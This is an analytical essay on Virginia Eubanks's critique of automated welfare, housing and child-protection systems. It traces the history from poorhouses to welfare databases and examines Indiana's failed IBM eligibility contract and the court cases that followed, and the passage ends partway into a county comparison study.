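# Virginia Eubanks on automated systems in American public services: welfare, housing, child protection and policing

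## What does Eubanks claim, and about which systems?

American public agencies use software to help decide who receives health insurance, food aid and cash, which homeless people are offered housing, and which families a child-protection agency investigates. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book of investigative reporting, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks examined three such systems. Indiana had automated applications for its welfare programmes. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for scarce housing. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave risk scores to families reported to its child-abuse hotline. Eubanks used the term "digital poorhouse" to mean the databases, eligibility software and risk scores that together monitor, sort and penalise people who use public assistance.

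Eubanks is an associate professor at the University at Albany, State University of New York, and a long-form reporter and essayist. Her book won two prizes and became a standard reference in a divided field. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, places it in a critical tradition that treats predictive systems in welfare as instruments of discipline and surveillance. A rival managerial tradition credits the same technology with earlier help, lower costs and wider access to services.

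### Benefits and child protection

Three benefit programmes come up throughout the argument. Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. The federal government and the states share the cost, and the states run it. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many Americans still call food stamps, pays for groceries. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) gives cash to poor families with children, usually for a limited time and with work requirements. SNAP is much larger than TANF. It had 36.6 million recipients in May 2026, down from 42.2 million a year earlier, according to *SNAP food aid enrollment drops 13%* (Fox 11 Los Angeles).

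People receive SNAP and cash aid on an Electronic Benefits Transfer (EBT) card, which works like a debit card. New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018) recounts that lawmakers hoped the card would spare people the derision that food stamps drew in grocery stores. The card also leaves a record of where and when someone used it.

Child protection works differently, because most families do not ask for it. An agency usually learns of a family through a report, most often from someone required by state law to report suspicions. The Children's Bureau describes the process in *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020). A worker screens the report in for investigation, or screens it out because it contains too little information or describes nothing that meets the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Caseworkers respond to a screened-in report within a few hours to a few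 days and may speak with the parents, the child, doctors and teachers. They then decide whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. If the agency thinks it needs a court's authority to keep the child safe, it opens a court case, and the judge can order the parents to accept services or order the child's removal to a relative or foster care. A child who seems to be in immediate danger may leave home before the investigation ends.

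Most child maltreatment reports stop at screening. In fiscal year 2024, agencies received about 4.365 million reports and screened in 47.1 percent of them, and investigators found 532,228 children to be victims, according to federal figures cited by Child Welfare Monitor (2026), a blog critical of recent efforts to scale back child protection. Neglect accounted for 65.4 percent of the maltreatment recorded that year and physical abuse for 15.7 percent, according to the Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026). The Children's Bureau acknowledges that neglect may result from a family's need for money and social support, so the most common allegation is also the one that investigators can most easily confuse with poverty.

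### Rules, rankings and predictions

The three systems in the book do different things with a person's information, and they fail in different ways.

A rule-based system applies criteria that people wrote in advance. For example, the software approves an application if the household's income is below the limit and the pay slip arrived by the deadline, and otherwise refuses it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use benefits eligibility as their example in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. They point out that programmers can mistranslate a policy into code or fill its gaps with their own choices, and that applicants can offer only the evidence for which the form has a field. In one system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Indiana's 2006 project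 was also rule-based. Its software took applications online, checked income and other details, and set benefit levels, while call centres took over from local caseworkers. Such a system can also produce procedural denials, in which someone loses a benefit over a missing step or document without anyone having found them ineligible.

In 2013, Los Angeles piloted a ranking tool called coordinated entry, a shared local process that assesses homeless people and ranks them for housing. Each person answered a short questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, and received a vulnerability score based on the answers. With a ranking, someone can meet every condition and still get nothing, because the outcome depends on how many others scored higher and how many homes there are. Disputes are therefore more about whether the questions measure need than whether the software followed the rules.

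To build a predictive risk model, developers choose an event to forecast, then use a statistical procedure to find which facts in past records tended to precede it and how much weight each should carry. The model applies those weights to a new family to estimate the chance of that event. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in use since August 2016, does this when reports of possible neglect come in, and gives hotline staff a score to consider in deciding whether to screen a report in.

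No database records abuse itself, so the developers of such a model must use a recorded event, such as removal to foster care, as a proxy. These records reflect what agencies do as well as what happens to children. Child Welfare Monitor notes that New Jersey found 1.2 child victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and Maine found 15.4, and considers it unlikely that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much maltreatment. A prediction is also harder to challenge than a decision based on a rule. An applicant can show that a clerk misread a pay slip, but a family cannot prove a high score wrong by never harming its child, because the score was only a probability.

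These kinds of system overlap in practice. A ranking may be based on points that people set by hand or on a model fitted to data, and a rule may specify what staff should do when a risk score is above a certain level.

### How Eubanks gathered her evidence

Eubanks began the research in 2014, after about twenty years of work on technology and poverty. She had taught in community technology centres and run design projects with women in low-income housing, and she says she was cautiously optimistic for the first decade. According to the book's introduction, reprinted in the Milwaukee Independent, she began in each place by approaching organisations that worked closely with the affected families. Over three years she conducted 105 interviews, sat in on family court, observed a child-abuse hotline, filed freedom-of-information requests and read court filings. She also interviewed caseworkers,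 administrators, policy-makers, scholars and police officers.

By starting with the families, Eubanks found things that official accounts tend to leave out. Russell-Prywata's review of the book describes the exasperation of people whom an agency expects to apply online when many have no internet access. Eubanks also heard from both parents and staff in Allegheny County, who worried about different errors. According to Harvard Law School's report of a talk she gave, the parents feared false positives, in which the tool marks a safe family as dangerous, while the staff who took the calls feared false negatives, in which it misses a child at risk.

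The same method limits what the book can establish. Organisations that help people in trouble with an agency will mostly know people in that situation, so the interviews can show how a harm happens but not how common it is. Eubanks chose her three cases because they were geographically spread out and showed automated decisions growing more complex within a decade, not as a sample of American welfare systems.

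Eubanks opens the book with her own experience. In October 2015 four men attacked her partner, days after she had started a new job and changed insurers. The new insurer refused more than $62,000 in surgery charges because its system held no start date for the policy, and fixing this took a year. Eubanks suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged the household, because the policy was new, some of the care had taken place late at night, the prescriptions included controlled painkillers, and the couple were unmarried. The insurer blamed a technical error, and she writes in the introduction that she will never know whether her suspicion was right. Later in the book she treats the flagging as fact, and Russell-Prywata's review attributes the loss of cover to an error in an automated assessment. Her evidence supports only the more cautious version in the introduction. The episode shows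 what it is like to face a decision that nobody will explain, and it led her to ask how people manage without savings, flexible hours or a helpful employer.

Eubanks's later work includes *The Shakedown State* (2022), which covers automated fraud detection and the debts that agencies claim from people on benefits. She is also editing a collection of oral histories from automated welfare systems in several countries with Andrea Quijada.

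### The thesis as five claims

Eubanks uses the name "digital poorhouse" to link today's systems to the poorhouses where nineteenth-century counties housed the destitute. She considers data analytics in poverty programmes "more evolution than revolution". She argues that the modern version deters people from claiming benefits, polices their spending and parenting, tries to predict their behaviour and punishes those who do not comply. In the process, she writes, it draws ever finer distinctions between the "deserving" and the "undeserving" poor.

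One could call this policing social boundaries, in the sense of deciding who counts as deserving and enforcing that decision. Eligibility rules, vulnerability scores and risk scores sort people, and agencies can enforce the results through a refusal letter, a low place in the queue or a caseworker's visit, without involving the police. Any programme with a budget has to draw lines between people, so Eubanks's argument must also show that these lines follow ideas about blame and good conduct rather than need, and that software makes them more rigid.

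Her case breaks down into five claims. They call for different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

Eubanks says that using public services exposes poor people to more surveillance. A family that pays privately for drug treatment leaves its records with a private clinic, whereas a family on Medicaid leaves them with the state. Her clearest example comes from Maine, where in 2014 Governor Paul LePage's administration searched EBT data and published a list of 3,650 cash withdrawals at smoke shops, liquor stores and out-of-state machines. The data showed where people had withdrawn money, not what they bought. Eubanks says the list made up 0.03 percent of 1.1 million withdrawals, but the correct figure is 0.33 percent, still a tiny share. Of the five claims, this is the easiest to check because it depends on which records an agency holds and about whom.

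Eubanks also argues that the tools divert or punish people whom they ought to help. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, she said that most people who are told they are ineligible will not try again, citing the experience of one woman in Indiana. Falling enrolment alone does not show that eligible people are being diverted. The recent drop in SNAP enrolment followed a federal law that tightened work requirements, and Fortune (2026) reported that those who lost aid include people who no longer meet the conditions and, according to advocates, some who still do. Only the second group counts as evidence of diversion. Dedyaev argues that the same systems contain both support and control, and that the balance depends on who bears the burden when the software wrongly flags someone. A system leans towards support if the agency bears it and towards control if the recipient does. This is a sharper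 test of Eubanks's claim than asking whether a tool is punitive by nature.

Eubanks's third claim is that agencies collect more data on marginal groups, use it to single them out for scrutiny, and so collect more. She calls this a "feedback loop of injustice" in *The Digital Poorhouse* (2018), an excerpt from her book in *Harper's Magazine*. In child protection, a parent's request for help would enter a database and raise a later score, the score would prompt an investigation, and the investigation would become another entry. Each step is plausible, but to show a loop, someone must follow the same families over time and find that the score itself changed what the agency did. Data on who has the most records at one point in time supports the claim about surveillance but doesn't settle whether this loop exists.

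Eubanks also claims that the tools hide political choices about scarcity. Designers told her that their systems were a kind of triage, needed because there was not enough to go round. In the Wharton interview, she answered that rationing is itself "a political decision", and said she feared officials were using software as an "empathy override" for choices too painful to make in person. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) quotes her complaint that questions about what citizens owe one another have turned into questions about matching need to resources and catching fraud. The paper also cites a counterexample from her own book, in which a 2016 homelessness strategy in Los Angeles drew on the coordinated entry system and more money for low-income housing followed. Rankings can therefore hide a shortage or help measure it, depending on how officials use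 the numbers.

Finally, Eubanks argues that the systems harm poor and working-class people of every race but do the most damage in low-income communities of colour. This claim compares people by both income and race, and evidence of a gap in one does not establish a gap in the other. According to the CWLA, 22.7 percent of the children whom agencies found to be victims in 2024 were African American, well above their share of the child population. Most of those findings did not involve a risk score. To attribute a racial disparity to a tool, a researcher has to show that the gap is wider with the tool than without it, and say whether the comparison adjusts for differences in risk.

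In 2000 Dorothy Allen, a young mother on welfare, told Eubanks that caseworkers used EBT cards to track what people bought, and warned that the middle class would be next. Eubanks came to agree, and she expects agencies to try out such systems where people have few means of objecting, then extend them to programmes like unemployment insurance and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

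## Is there a line from the poorhouse to the welfare database?

Eubanks begins her history with the depression of 1819, which left about a quarter of free adult men in the United States out of work. In her opening chapter, excerpted in Macmillan's *From Poorhouse to Database*, she writes that commentators worried less about suffering than about "pauperism", or dependence on public aid. Many poor people received food, fuel and medical care in their own homes, a practice known as outdoor relief. In 1821 Josiah Quincy III, whom Massachusetts had appointed to study the problem, divided paupers into the "impotent", who could not work because of old age, infancy or illness, and the "able", who he believed were shirking. Quincy wanted to refuse public aid to anyone who would not enter a poorhouse. Three years later John Van Ness Yates recommended that New York build a poorhouse in every county,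 and within a decade the state had 55.

Poorhouses worked as a deterrent. In Troy, Eubanks's home town, the county superintendent won the contract to run the poorhouse by offering to keep each inmate for $1 a week, and in return got unlimited use of their labour. Legislative investigators found in 1857 that the poorhouse had confined mentally ill people to cells of 4½ by 7 feet for as long as six months.

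This makes the poorhouse an awkward forerunner of the database. A county that relied on a dreadful poorhouse needed to know almost nothing about applicants, because the conditions deterred anyone who could manage without it. The movement that followed is a closer forerunner of the database.

### Scientific charity and the case file

In 1884 Josephine Shaw Lowell, a founder of the Charity Organization Society of New York City, urged governments to stop giving relief to struggling families. She argued that aid without a prior moral investigation encouraged idleness, and that private charities could do the job better if they became more scientific. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, Eubanks describes how investigators, including police officers, looked into every part of an applicant's life and checked the story with neighbours, shopkeepers,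 doctors and clergy. These investigations produced files and were the beginning of casework.

Lowell's allies believed their method would cure patronage and favouritism, much as today's designers hope a model will reduce caseworkers' bias. Eubanks argues that the movement built its own prejudices into its procedures. It refused aid to newly freed Black Americans and supported limits on immigration. She also links the movement to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, sent out researchers to draw up family trees that supposedly showed how poverty and "imbecility" passed down the generations.

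In *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, an interview with Sam Adler-Bell (2018), Eubanks called these records the first "big data" set in the country. That description is loose, because the federal census had used punched-card machines since 1890. The office also did not hand out relief, but it shared with later welfare systems the assumption that the causes of poverty lie in the family and that a patient enough investigator can find them there.

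Public cash relief became a national programme in 1935, when the Social Security Act created Aid to Dependent Children, later renamed Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) and eventually replaced by TANF. The act also set up social insurance for workers, but excluded farm and domestic workers, who made up a large share of the Black workforce. Eubanks argues that this created a two-tier welfare state. Insurance was relatively generous, while states and localities set the benefits and rules for everyone else. Many states required a "suitable home", a phrase so vague that a caseworker could use it to refuse almost any mother. *Comparing the New (TANF) with the Old (AFDC)* notes that welfare offices often turned away poor Black families in rural areas, and that the rolls grew when those families moved to cities and advocates helped them apply.

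### The welfare rights movement and the right to a hearing

In 1963 Johnnie Tillmon and five friends began organising welfare recipients in a public housing project in Watts, Los Angeles. Yvonne Bramble, in *I am a statistic*, traces how such groups joined to form the National Welfare Rights Organization, which had more than 30,000 members by 1968. They objected to caseworkers raiding homes at night to look for a man, since a mother could lose her benefit over a relationship. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled against the "man-in-the-house" rule, the legal basis for these raids.

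The movement's best-known legal protection came two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The case involved twenty New York City residents who had lost their benefits or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his because he refused treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. When the suits began, the city did not have to give any warning before stopping benefits. It then began sending recipients a letter with its reasons and giving them seven days to request a review by a senior official. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could appear in person only at a later hearing, after the payments had stopped.

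The Court held that this order of events violated due process under the Fourteenth Amendment. Before it cuts off aid, an agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons. The recipient must be able to speak to the decision-maker, present evidence and question hostile witnesses, and may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decision-maker must be impartial and must state the reasons and evidence relied on. The Court thought the recipient's interest clearly outweighed the cost of hearings, because a mistaken termination could remove "the very means by which to live while he waits". It also treated welfare as an entitlement for those who qualify. The ruling dealt with people already receiving aid and did not settle what an agency owes new applicants.

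### What the first computers did

Eubanks expected to find that welfare offices had computerised in the 1980s or 1990s. She told CityLab (2018) that in the New York State Archives she instead traced the change to the late 1960s and early 1970s, as the welfare rights movement was opening up the rolls. She told Adler-Bell that the court victories came between 1968 and 1970 and that the new tools were in place by 1971, and said, "It's a backlash." New York designed its Welfare Management System over the following years, and Eubanks (2013) found the state still using it to manage case files and calculate eligibility for hundreds of thousands of families.

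Matching was the simplest of the new techniques. A program looks for people who are on two lists that agencies keep for different purposes. *New Computer System Used Against Poor* (1976), an article in the radical newspaper Fifth Estate, describes an early example in Michigan. The state compared its welfare file with its own payroll, using Social Security numbers and the first four letters of surnames, and found 1,876 women with both a civil service job and a welfare grant. It also planned to check tax returns and unemployment records.

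A match was not proof of fraud. Until 1981 federal law required welfare offices to ignore the first $30 of monthly earnings, a third of the rest, and work expenses, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Aid to Families with Dependent Children and Related Programs* (1996). A woman could therefore lawfully receive a grant while holding a low-paid state job, so someone still had to check whether she had reported the job. The Michigan department was still sorting the cases when the article appeared.

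California had larger ambitions. In August 1970 Governor Ronald Reagan's administration formed a task force to control welfare costs, fraud and error, and one of its first proposals was a computer network linking the state to all 58 county welfare offices. Bramble shows that the state's own finance department, the legislature's analyst and several counties objected to the cost and doubted it would work. The project had ended by January 1973. The state's 1971 welfare reform produced a more modest fraud-auditing system, the Earnings Clearance System, which activists challenged in court.

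In 1996, Congress tightened the rules first and the software followed. The law that replaced AFDC with TANF set a lifetime limit of 60 months with few exceptions, so states had to track how long each parent had received aid, including in earlier spells. The Global Family Research Project's *Welfare Information and the New Federalism* describes research by the Rockefeller Institute of Government, which found that states urgently needed better information systems to run their new programmes.

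### Did computers shrink the rolls?

Eubanks told CityLab that the rolls began to drop when the new technology arrived and have kept falling since, but the federal figures do not show this. HHS's *Trends in the AFDC Caseload since 1962* reports rapid growth from 1967 to 1973, further growth until 1976, and a record high in 1994. The House committee's report also gives the share of poor children receiving AFDC, which did fall sharply for a time.

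| Year | Families on AFDC (millions) | Children on AFDC as a percentage of poor children |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.9 | 58.5 |
| 1973 | 3.1 | 80.5 |
| 1982 | 3.6 | 49.6 |
| 1994 | 5.0 | 61.7 |

Most of the fall in coverage between 1973 and 1982 came from rising poverty. The number of children on AFDC fell by about 13 percent, from 7.8 million to 6.8 million. The committee's percentages imply that the number of poor children rose by about 40 percent over the same years, from 9.6 million to 13.6 million. If the rolls had stayed at their 1973 level, coverage would still have dropped to about 57 percent.

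A weaker version of Eubanks's argument could still hold despite this. A relief programme should grow when poverty does, and an agency that turns away newly poor families can keep its rolls flat while reaching a much smaller share of the poor. But the figures do not support her statement to Adler-Bell that "officials started culling the rolls" by technical means in the early 1970s, at least for the country as a whole. They also show that states had less visible ways to save money. The average monthly grant per family lost 47 percent of its value between 1970 and 1995, partly because families were smaller and partly because benefits did not keep up with prices.

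The clearest drops in the welfare rolls followed changes in the law. The number of families on AFDC fell by 8 percent in 1982, during a recession, after Congress restricted eligibility. The caseload had already been falling for two years when Congress passed the 1996 law, but it fell much more afterward. Eubanks herself reports that almost 8.5 million people left the rolls between 1996 and 2006, and that less than 10 percent of people in poverty now receive cash assistance. That percentage leaves out SNAP, which reaches far more people. The Congressional Research Service points out that TANF rewards states for smaller caseloads, because a state can meet its targets for getting recipients into work partly or wholly by having fewer recipients.

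### The pressure to reduce errors

Federal pressure to reduce payment errors gave welfare offices another reason to tighten their procedures. William Simon's *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983), which draws on his work as a lawyer for welfare recipients in Boston from 1979 to 1981, describes a federal programme called Quality Control. Reviewers re-examined a sample of each state's cases to estimate how many of its payments were wrong. From 1973, the federal government threatened to withhold money from states with too many errors. That year, reviewers found errors in 41 percent of cases and 17 percent of spending.

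Many of these errors had little to do with whether a family was poor. In 1979 the federal government told Massachusetts that 14.9 percent of its payments were in error and that it faced nearly $5 million in penalties. Missing Social Security numbers and missing registrations for a work programme accounted for 41 percent of the error rate. The state pulled every recipient's file and threatened to cut off those without the right documents. It could have asked the other agencies whether people had registered, but did not. Simon also recalls a mother who lost her grant because she could not get a letter from one of her children's schools in August, when the school office was closed. A caseworker carried out this denial by hand, but it was the same kind of procedural denial that Indiana would later issue in bulk.

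Simon also complicates Eubanks's account of the legal victories. Lawyers had attacked caseworkers' discretion because caseworkers used it to police women's private lives, and reformers replaced vague standards with detailed rules. The rules were easier to enforce but less sensitive to a family's circumstances. For example, one Massachusetts form told the worker to average a person's last three weekly pay slips and multiply by 4.3 to get a monthly income. Someone who earned $100 a week but worked only three weeks a month would earn $300, but the form would show $430. A worker who followed the form was already applying fixed steps as a program does, even when the result was wrong. So the movement's success may have made automation easier for reasons unrelated to revenge.

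The dates help only a little to separate these explanations. California's plans came before the federal penalties, so the penalties cannot explain them, and a task force created to cut costs is good evidence of what the state wanted. Bramble writes from an openly anti-capitalist position and calls the programme counterinsurgency, but the sequence of proposals she describes supports the narrower point about intent. Michigan's matching came after the penalties began, so either motive could explain it. Federal funding also mattered. *The Big Blue Welfare State*, a paper on the business history of welfare computing, argues that IBM and private consultants spread systems from state to state by helping governments short of cash to claim federal matching funds. One eligibility system went from Alaska to North Dakota and then to Mississippi.

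But reducing errors was itself a political choice. The federal penalties applied to money wrongly paid out, so refusing a doubtful case was safer than approving it. *Management of the AFDC Program*, a federal review, reports that courts struck down the first set of penalties because the permitted error levels were arbitrary. It also found that the programme's savings were overstated. Hostility to welfare could therefore operate through a rule about accuracy, since an administrator who only wanted to avoid a penalty would do much the same as one who wanted fewer people on the rolls.

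### A cycle rather than a line

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward described this history as a cycle. In their view, as Dedyaev summarises it, relief has always served to regulate poor people, and governments expand it in periods of instability and tighten it when order returns. This fits the rise in AFDC during the protests of the late 1960s better than an account of steadily growing control. The backlash Eubanks describes would then be the tightening phase of the cycle.

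Neither account covers every expansion. The slumps of 1819 and the 1870s led to poorhouses and moral investigation, but the depression of the 1930s led to a federal cash programme. That programme grew from 534,000 people in 1936 to 3.0 million in 1960, according to federal figures in *Aid to Families with Dependent Children and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*. The rolls grew again between 1989 and 1993, when computers were well established in welfare offices. The Congressional Budget Office attributed just over half of that growth to an increase in families headed by women and about a quarter to the weak economy. Even during the backlash, President Nixon proposed a guaranteed minimum income, though it would have left a family of four well below the poverty line. The National Welfare Rights Organization countered with $5,500 a year for such a family. Nixon's plan failed because neither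 conservatives nor progressives liked it.

Computers did change what it was like to receive aid. The political scientist John Gilliom, who later wrote *Overseers of the Poor* (2001), interviewed officials, caseworkers and 48 mothers on welfare in Appalachian Ohio in 1994 and 1995. *Everyday Surveillance, Everyday Resistance* reports that the mothers resented the computer monitoring and found it degrading, and that resistance and evasion were widespread. The House committee cites a separate study of single mothers on AFDC in four cities, in which 46 percent hid work from the welfare office and 86 percent had undeclared help from family, friends or others. The systems made such help riskier but were far from detecting everything. Gilliom also found that the mothers rarely talked about a right to privacy. Eubanks heard much the same from the people she interviewed, who cared more about deciding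 for themselves how to raise their children, how to spend their money and where to live.

The continuity Eubanks describes is strongest in the means test, the requirement that people prove they are poor enough, and often well-behaved enough, to deserve help. The best comparison is Social Security, which Eubanks (2013) holds up in *Caseworkers vs Computers* as a public programme that automated successfully. IBM punched-card machines handled its records from the New Deal onwards, decades before computers reached most county welfare offices. Social Security works out a pension from the credits a worker has earned. It may withhold some of the money from people who keep working before full retirement age, but it doesn't need to ask retired workers about their savings or who lives with them.

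## What happened when Indiana automated welfare eligibility?

Indiana's project kept the means test but changed how people had to prove they met it. Governor Mitch Daniels called the existing arrangements "America's worst welfare system". According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), he and senior officials planned to replace them with "remote eligibility", a model already tried in Texas that removed the need for a meeting at the county office.

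The governor's description was harsher than the figures supported. The economists Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that Indiana's food stamp error rates in fiscal year 2007 were slightly above the national average but below those of Ohio and Michigan. But in one fraud case, a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church took $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid, and officials worried that close relationships between caseworkers and recipients encouraged more fraud.

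In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and a group of partner companies. The state wanted faster and more accurate decisions, easier access, less fraud, lower administrative costs and more recipients in work. It kept control of policy and the final decision on each case. The Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA) ran Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid, and about 1,500 of its 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

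Under the contract, IBM could earn bonuses or pay penalties based on how accurately it processed cases, but only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened. Separate penalties covered timeliness, and the two sides agreed to apply some of those earlier. So during the rollout IBM could lose money for deciding cases slowly, while the contract's main measure of accuracy was not yet in force.

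### From a caseworker to a queue

Under the old system, a local caseworker was responsible for a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the process. The new system split each case into tasks and put them in a computerised queue for whichever worker was free. Applicants spoke to a different operator each time they called. They sent their documents to a central scanning site in the city of Marion. Eubanks reports that advocates called the site a black hole because so many documents disappeared there. Because the new files were electronic, people already on benefits also had to resubmit papers that the county office held only as hard copies.

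A parent with two part-time jobs who applied for food stamps in an automated county would have followed the formal steps, as set out in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). Wu and Meyer describe what went wrong with those steps.

The agency's computer first schedules an interview, usually by phone. If the parent is at work or in hospital when the call comes, she misses a required step.

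After the interview she receives Form 2032, a checklist of what she must verify, such as her identity, income and bank accounts. The boxes that apply to her are already ticked, and the form lists examples of acceptable documents. With two jobs, she must collect records from both employers. If she is unsure what counts, the form's instructions are to call her interviewer, but the call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered.

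She then has to get every page to the scanning site before the deadline. Staff there may fail to process a page, or may file it under the wrong category, where the next worker does not find it. About 11,000 documents were waiting in December 2007. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 had been lost, according to Eubanks, as cited by Wu and Meyer.

When the deadline passes, a worker who has never spoken to the parent sees that one document is missing, which is enough for a denial. Staff often assumed that the mistake was the applicant's. Eubanks also found that call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials early to make their performance look more timely, and told people to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months.

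The denial notice gives a code and a stock phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The parent can't tell from it which pay slip was missing or whether the agency ever received it. If she is approved, she must repeat a shorter version of the process six or twelve months later.

Small error rates add up quickly in a process like this. Suppose an eligible applicant has to pass ten steps, each step goes right 95 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated. The chance of getting through without an error is about 60 percent (0.95^10). To get 95 percent of eligible people through, each step would have to go right about 99.5 percent of the time.

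By the same calculation, if a caseworker caught and corrected half of the errors, about 78 percent of eligible applicants would get through instead of 60 percent. If applicants had to complete the ten steps twice with no errors corrected, only about 36 percent would get through. In practice, errors are not independent. Someone who is deaf or seriously ill is likely to fail at several steps, so the failures are concentrated among fewer people.

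### Denials, errors and two cases

Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 percent more than in the three years before. This increase is a poor measure of what the new system did. The system started in October 2007 in only 12 of the state's 92 counties, and it never covered more than 48 percent of the caseload. Denials also rise when more people apply, as happened in the recession, and the total includes people who did not qualify.

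By Eubanks's account, the combined error rate for food stamp decisions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent, mostly because the state wrongly turned people away. She puts wrongful denials at 12.2 percent of applicants. Wu and Meyer, using federal audits of households already receiving benefits, found that the share of Indiana households receiving too much in food stamps fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Both findings can be true, because an agency that demands more proof will overpay fewer people and wrongly refuse more.

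Eubanks's book describes the wrongful denial of Medicaid to Sophie Stipes, a six-year-old with severe disabilities who was fed through a tube. She received a letter saying that she would lose Medicaid because she had failed to cooperate. Her parents went to the governor's office in Indianapolis with an advocate, and the state restored her coverage.

Omega Young of Evansville missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid in 2008 because she was in hospital with cancer. She had called to explain, but the state cut off her benefits. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day. The state later cited a case with the same details in its lawsuit against IBM, as Wu and Meyer note, although the contract gave the state the final decision on eligibility.

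### The end of the contract

Problems appeared as soon as the first 12 counties went live, but the state approved two more waves, adding 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 in May. The head of the FSSA told legislators that May that Indiana was serving more people, and faster, than ever before. In December, a month before the rollout stopped, the governor called the new system far better than the old one.

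In March 2009 a new FSSA secretary, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, wrongly categorised documents and high staff turnover. The two sides agreed on a corrective plan in July. Shortly afterwards the federal Medicaid agency told Indiana it was breaking federal rules, after complaints that people had lost cover improperly and had not been told how to appeal. Murphy said in September that IBM had added staff and improved its technology but that applications were not moving any faster. In October she gave notice that the ten-year contract would end in December 2009, less than three years after it began.

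Indiana then adopted what officials called a hybrid system. It kept the electronic files and much of the technology, but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave people more chances to see a caseworker in person.

### The state against IBM

The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. The main question was whether IBM's breach was "material", meaning serious enough to entitle the state to end the contract for cause. After a six-week trial, the judge ruled in 2012 that it was not, and gave weight to the benefits the state had gained. According to the judge, these included an electronic application system, more recipients in work, lower administrative costs and an end to "rampant" fraud.

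The state's Court of Appeals disagreed in 2014. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, it held that the "heart of this contract was to provide services to the poor" within federal law, and that IBM had failed to do this.

The Indiana Supreme Court reached the same result two years later on narrower grounds. It applied the contract's own test, under which a series of smaller breaches could together be material "considering this Agreement as a whole". The court found no single decisive failure. It relied on IBM's repeated failure to meet timeliness targets, which the trial judge had described as "consistently missing the mark". It also relied on the state's dissatisfaction, which IBM's own witnesses called reasonable, and on IBM's failure to help the state meet its aims.

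IBM blamed the recession, floods in 2008 and a surge of applications for a new state health plan. The court rejected all three explanations based on the terms of the contract. IBM had not requested a change because of the recession or given formal notice about the floods, and the state had already paid it extra for the health plan. IBM also argued that the real problem was the state's plan to end face-to-face meetings. The court answered that IBM would presumably not have signed if it had thought the plan unworkable. The ruling settled which party bore the risk under the contract, but a bad plan could still have caused the harm.

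The trial court awarded the state $128 million in damages and credited IBM with $49.5 million for equipment and subcontracts that the state had taken over, plus some fees for extra work. This left IBM owing about $78.2 million. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). IBM had already received more than $437 million in fees. In 2020 the Court of Appeals rejected a further attempt by the state to collect more, as The Indiana Lawyer's *COA denies state’s bid to get additional money from IBM* reports.

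Almost all of the state's damages, $125 million, were for the added cost of moving to the hybrid system. Justice Slaughter dissented on this point, arguing that IBM had never agreed to provide local offices and extra staff, and that these costs came from the state's decision to buy a different and more expensive system.

### The ruling on denial notices

None of this money compensated people who had lost benefits. The ACLU of Indiana filed a class action on their behalf, *Perdue v. Gargano*, in 2008.

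Sheila Perdue had received food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years when the FSSA told her in December 2007 that she had to renew. She has severe nerve damage in both ears and does not hear well on the phone. She struggled to follow the phone interview and asked to meet in person, but the interviewer refused. She then took her papers to an FSSA help centre, where nobody helped her, and filled in the forms as best she could. Months later the agency told her it was ending her benefits because she had failed to cooperate.

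The Indiana Supreme Court decided three questions in March 2012, and first held that the denial notices were unconstitutional. It applied the standard of detailed notice from *Goldberg v. Kelly* and said a notice must give the facts behind the decision in that person's case. The state argued that applicants could work out what was missing by comparing the notice with Form 2032. The court replied that leaving people to deduce the reason was "no process at all".

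The state won on the second question. The plaintiffs had argued that federal law allowed a food stamp denial only when someone refused to cooperate, not when they failed to. The court held that a state may deny an application over missing documents if the agency has first given the help that federal rules require. The plaintiffs had not asked the court to decide whether Indiana had given that help, so the court did not rule on whether the individual denials were correct.

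Finally, the court held that the FSSA had violated disability law by making no allowance for Perdue's hearing impairment. The agency had to accommodate disabled applicants even before it knew whether they qualified for benefits. But the court overturned the part of the trial judge's order that required the agency to give Perdue a caseworker, because other kinds of help might be enough. The ruling still allowed Indiana to deny benefits over paperwork, as long as it specified which documents were at issue. The ACLU says the ruling led the FSSA to change its intake process.

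### Comparing counties with and without the system

The best evidence on the scale of the damage comes from the way the rollout stopped partway. With 59 counties on the new system and 33 still on the old one, Wu and Meyer could compare enrolment in the two groups before and after the change, a method called difference-in-differences. They used state records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to federal tax data. Their basic model was:

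log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + controls + error

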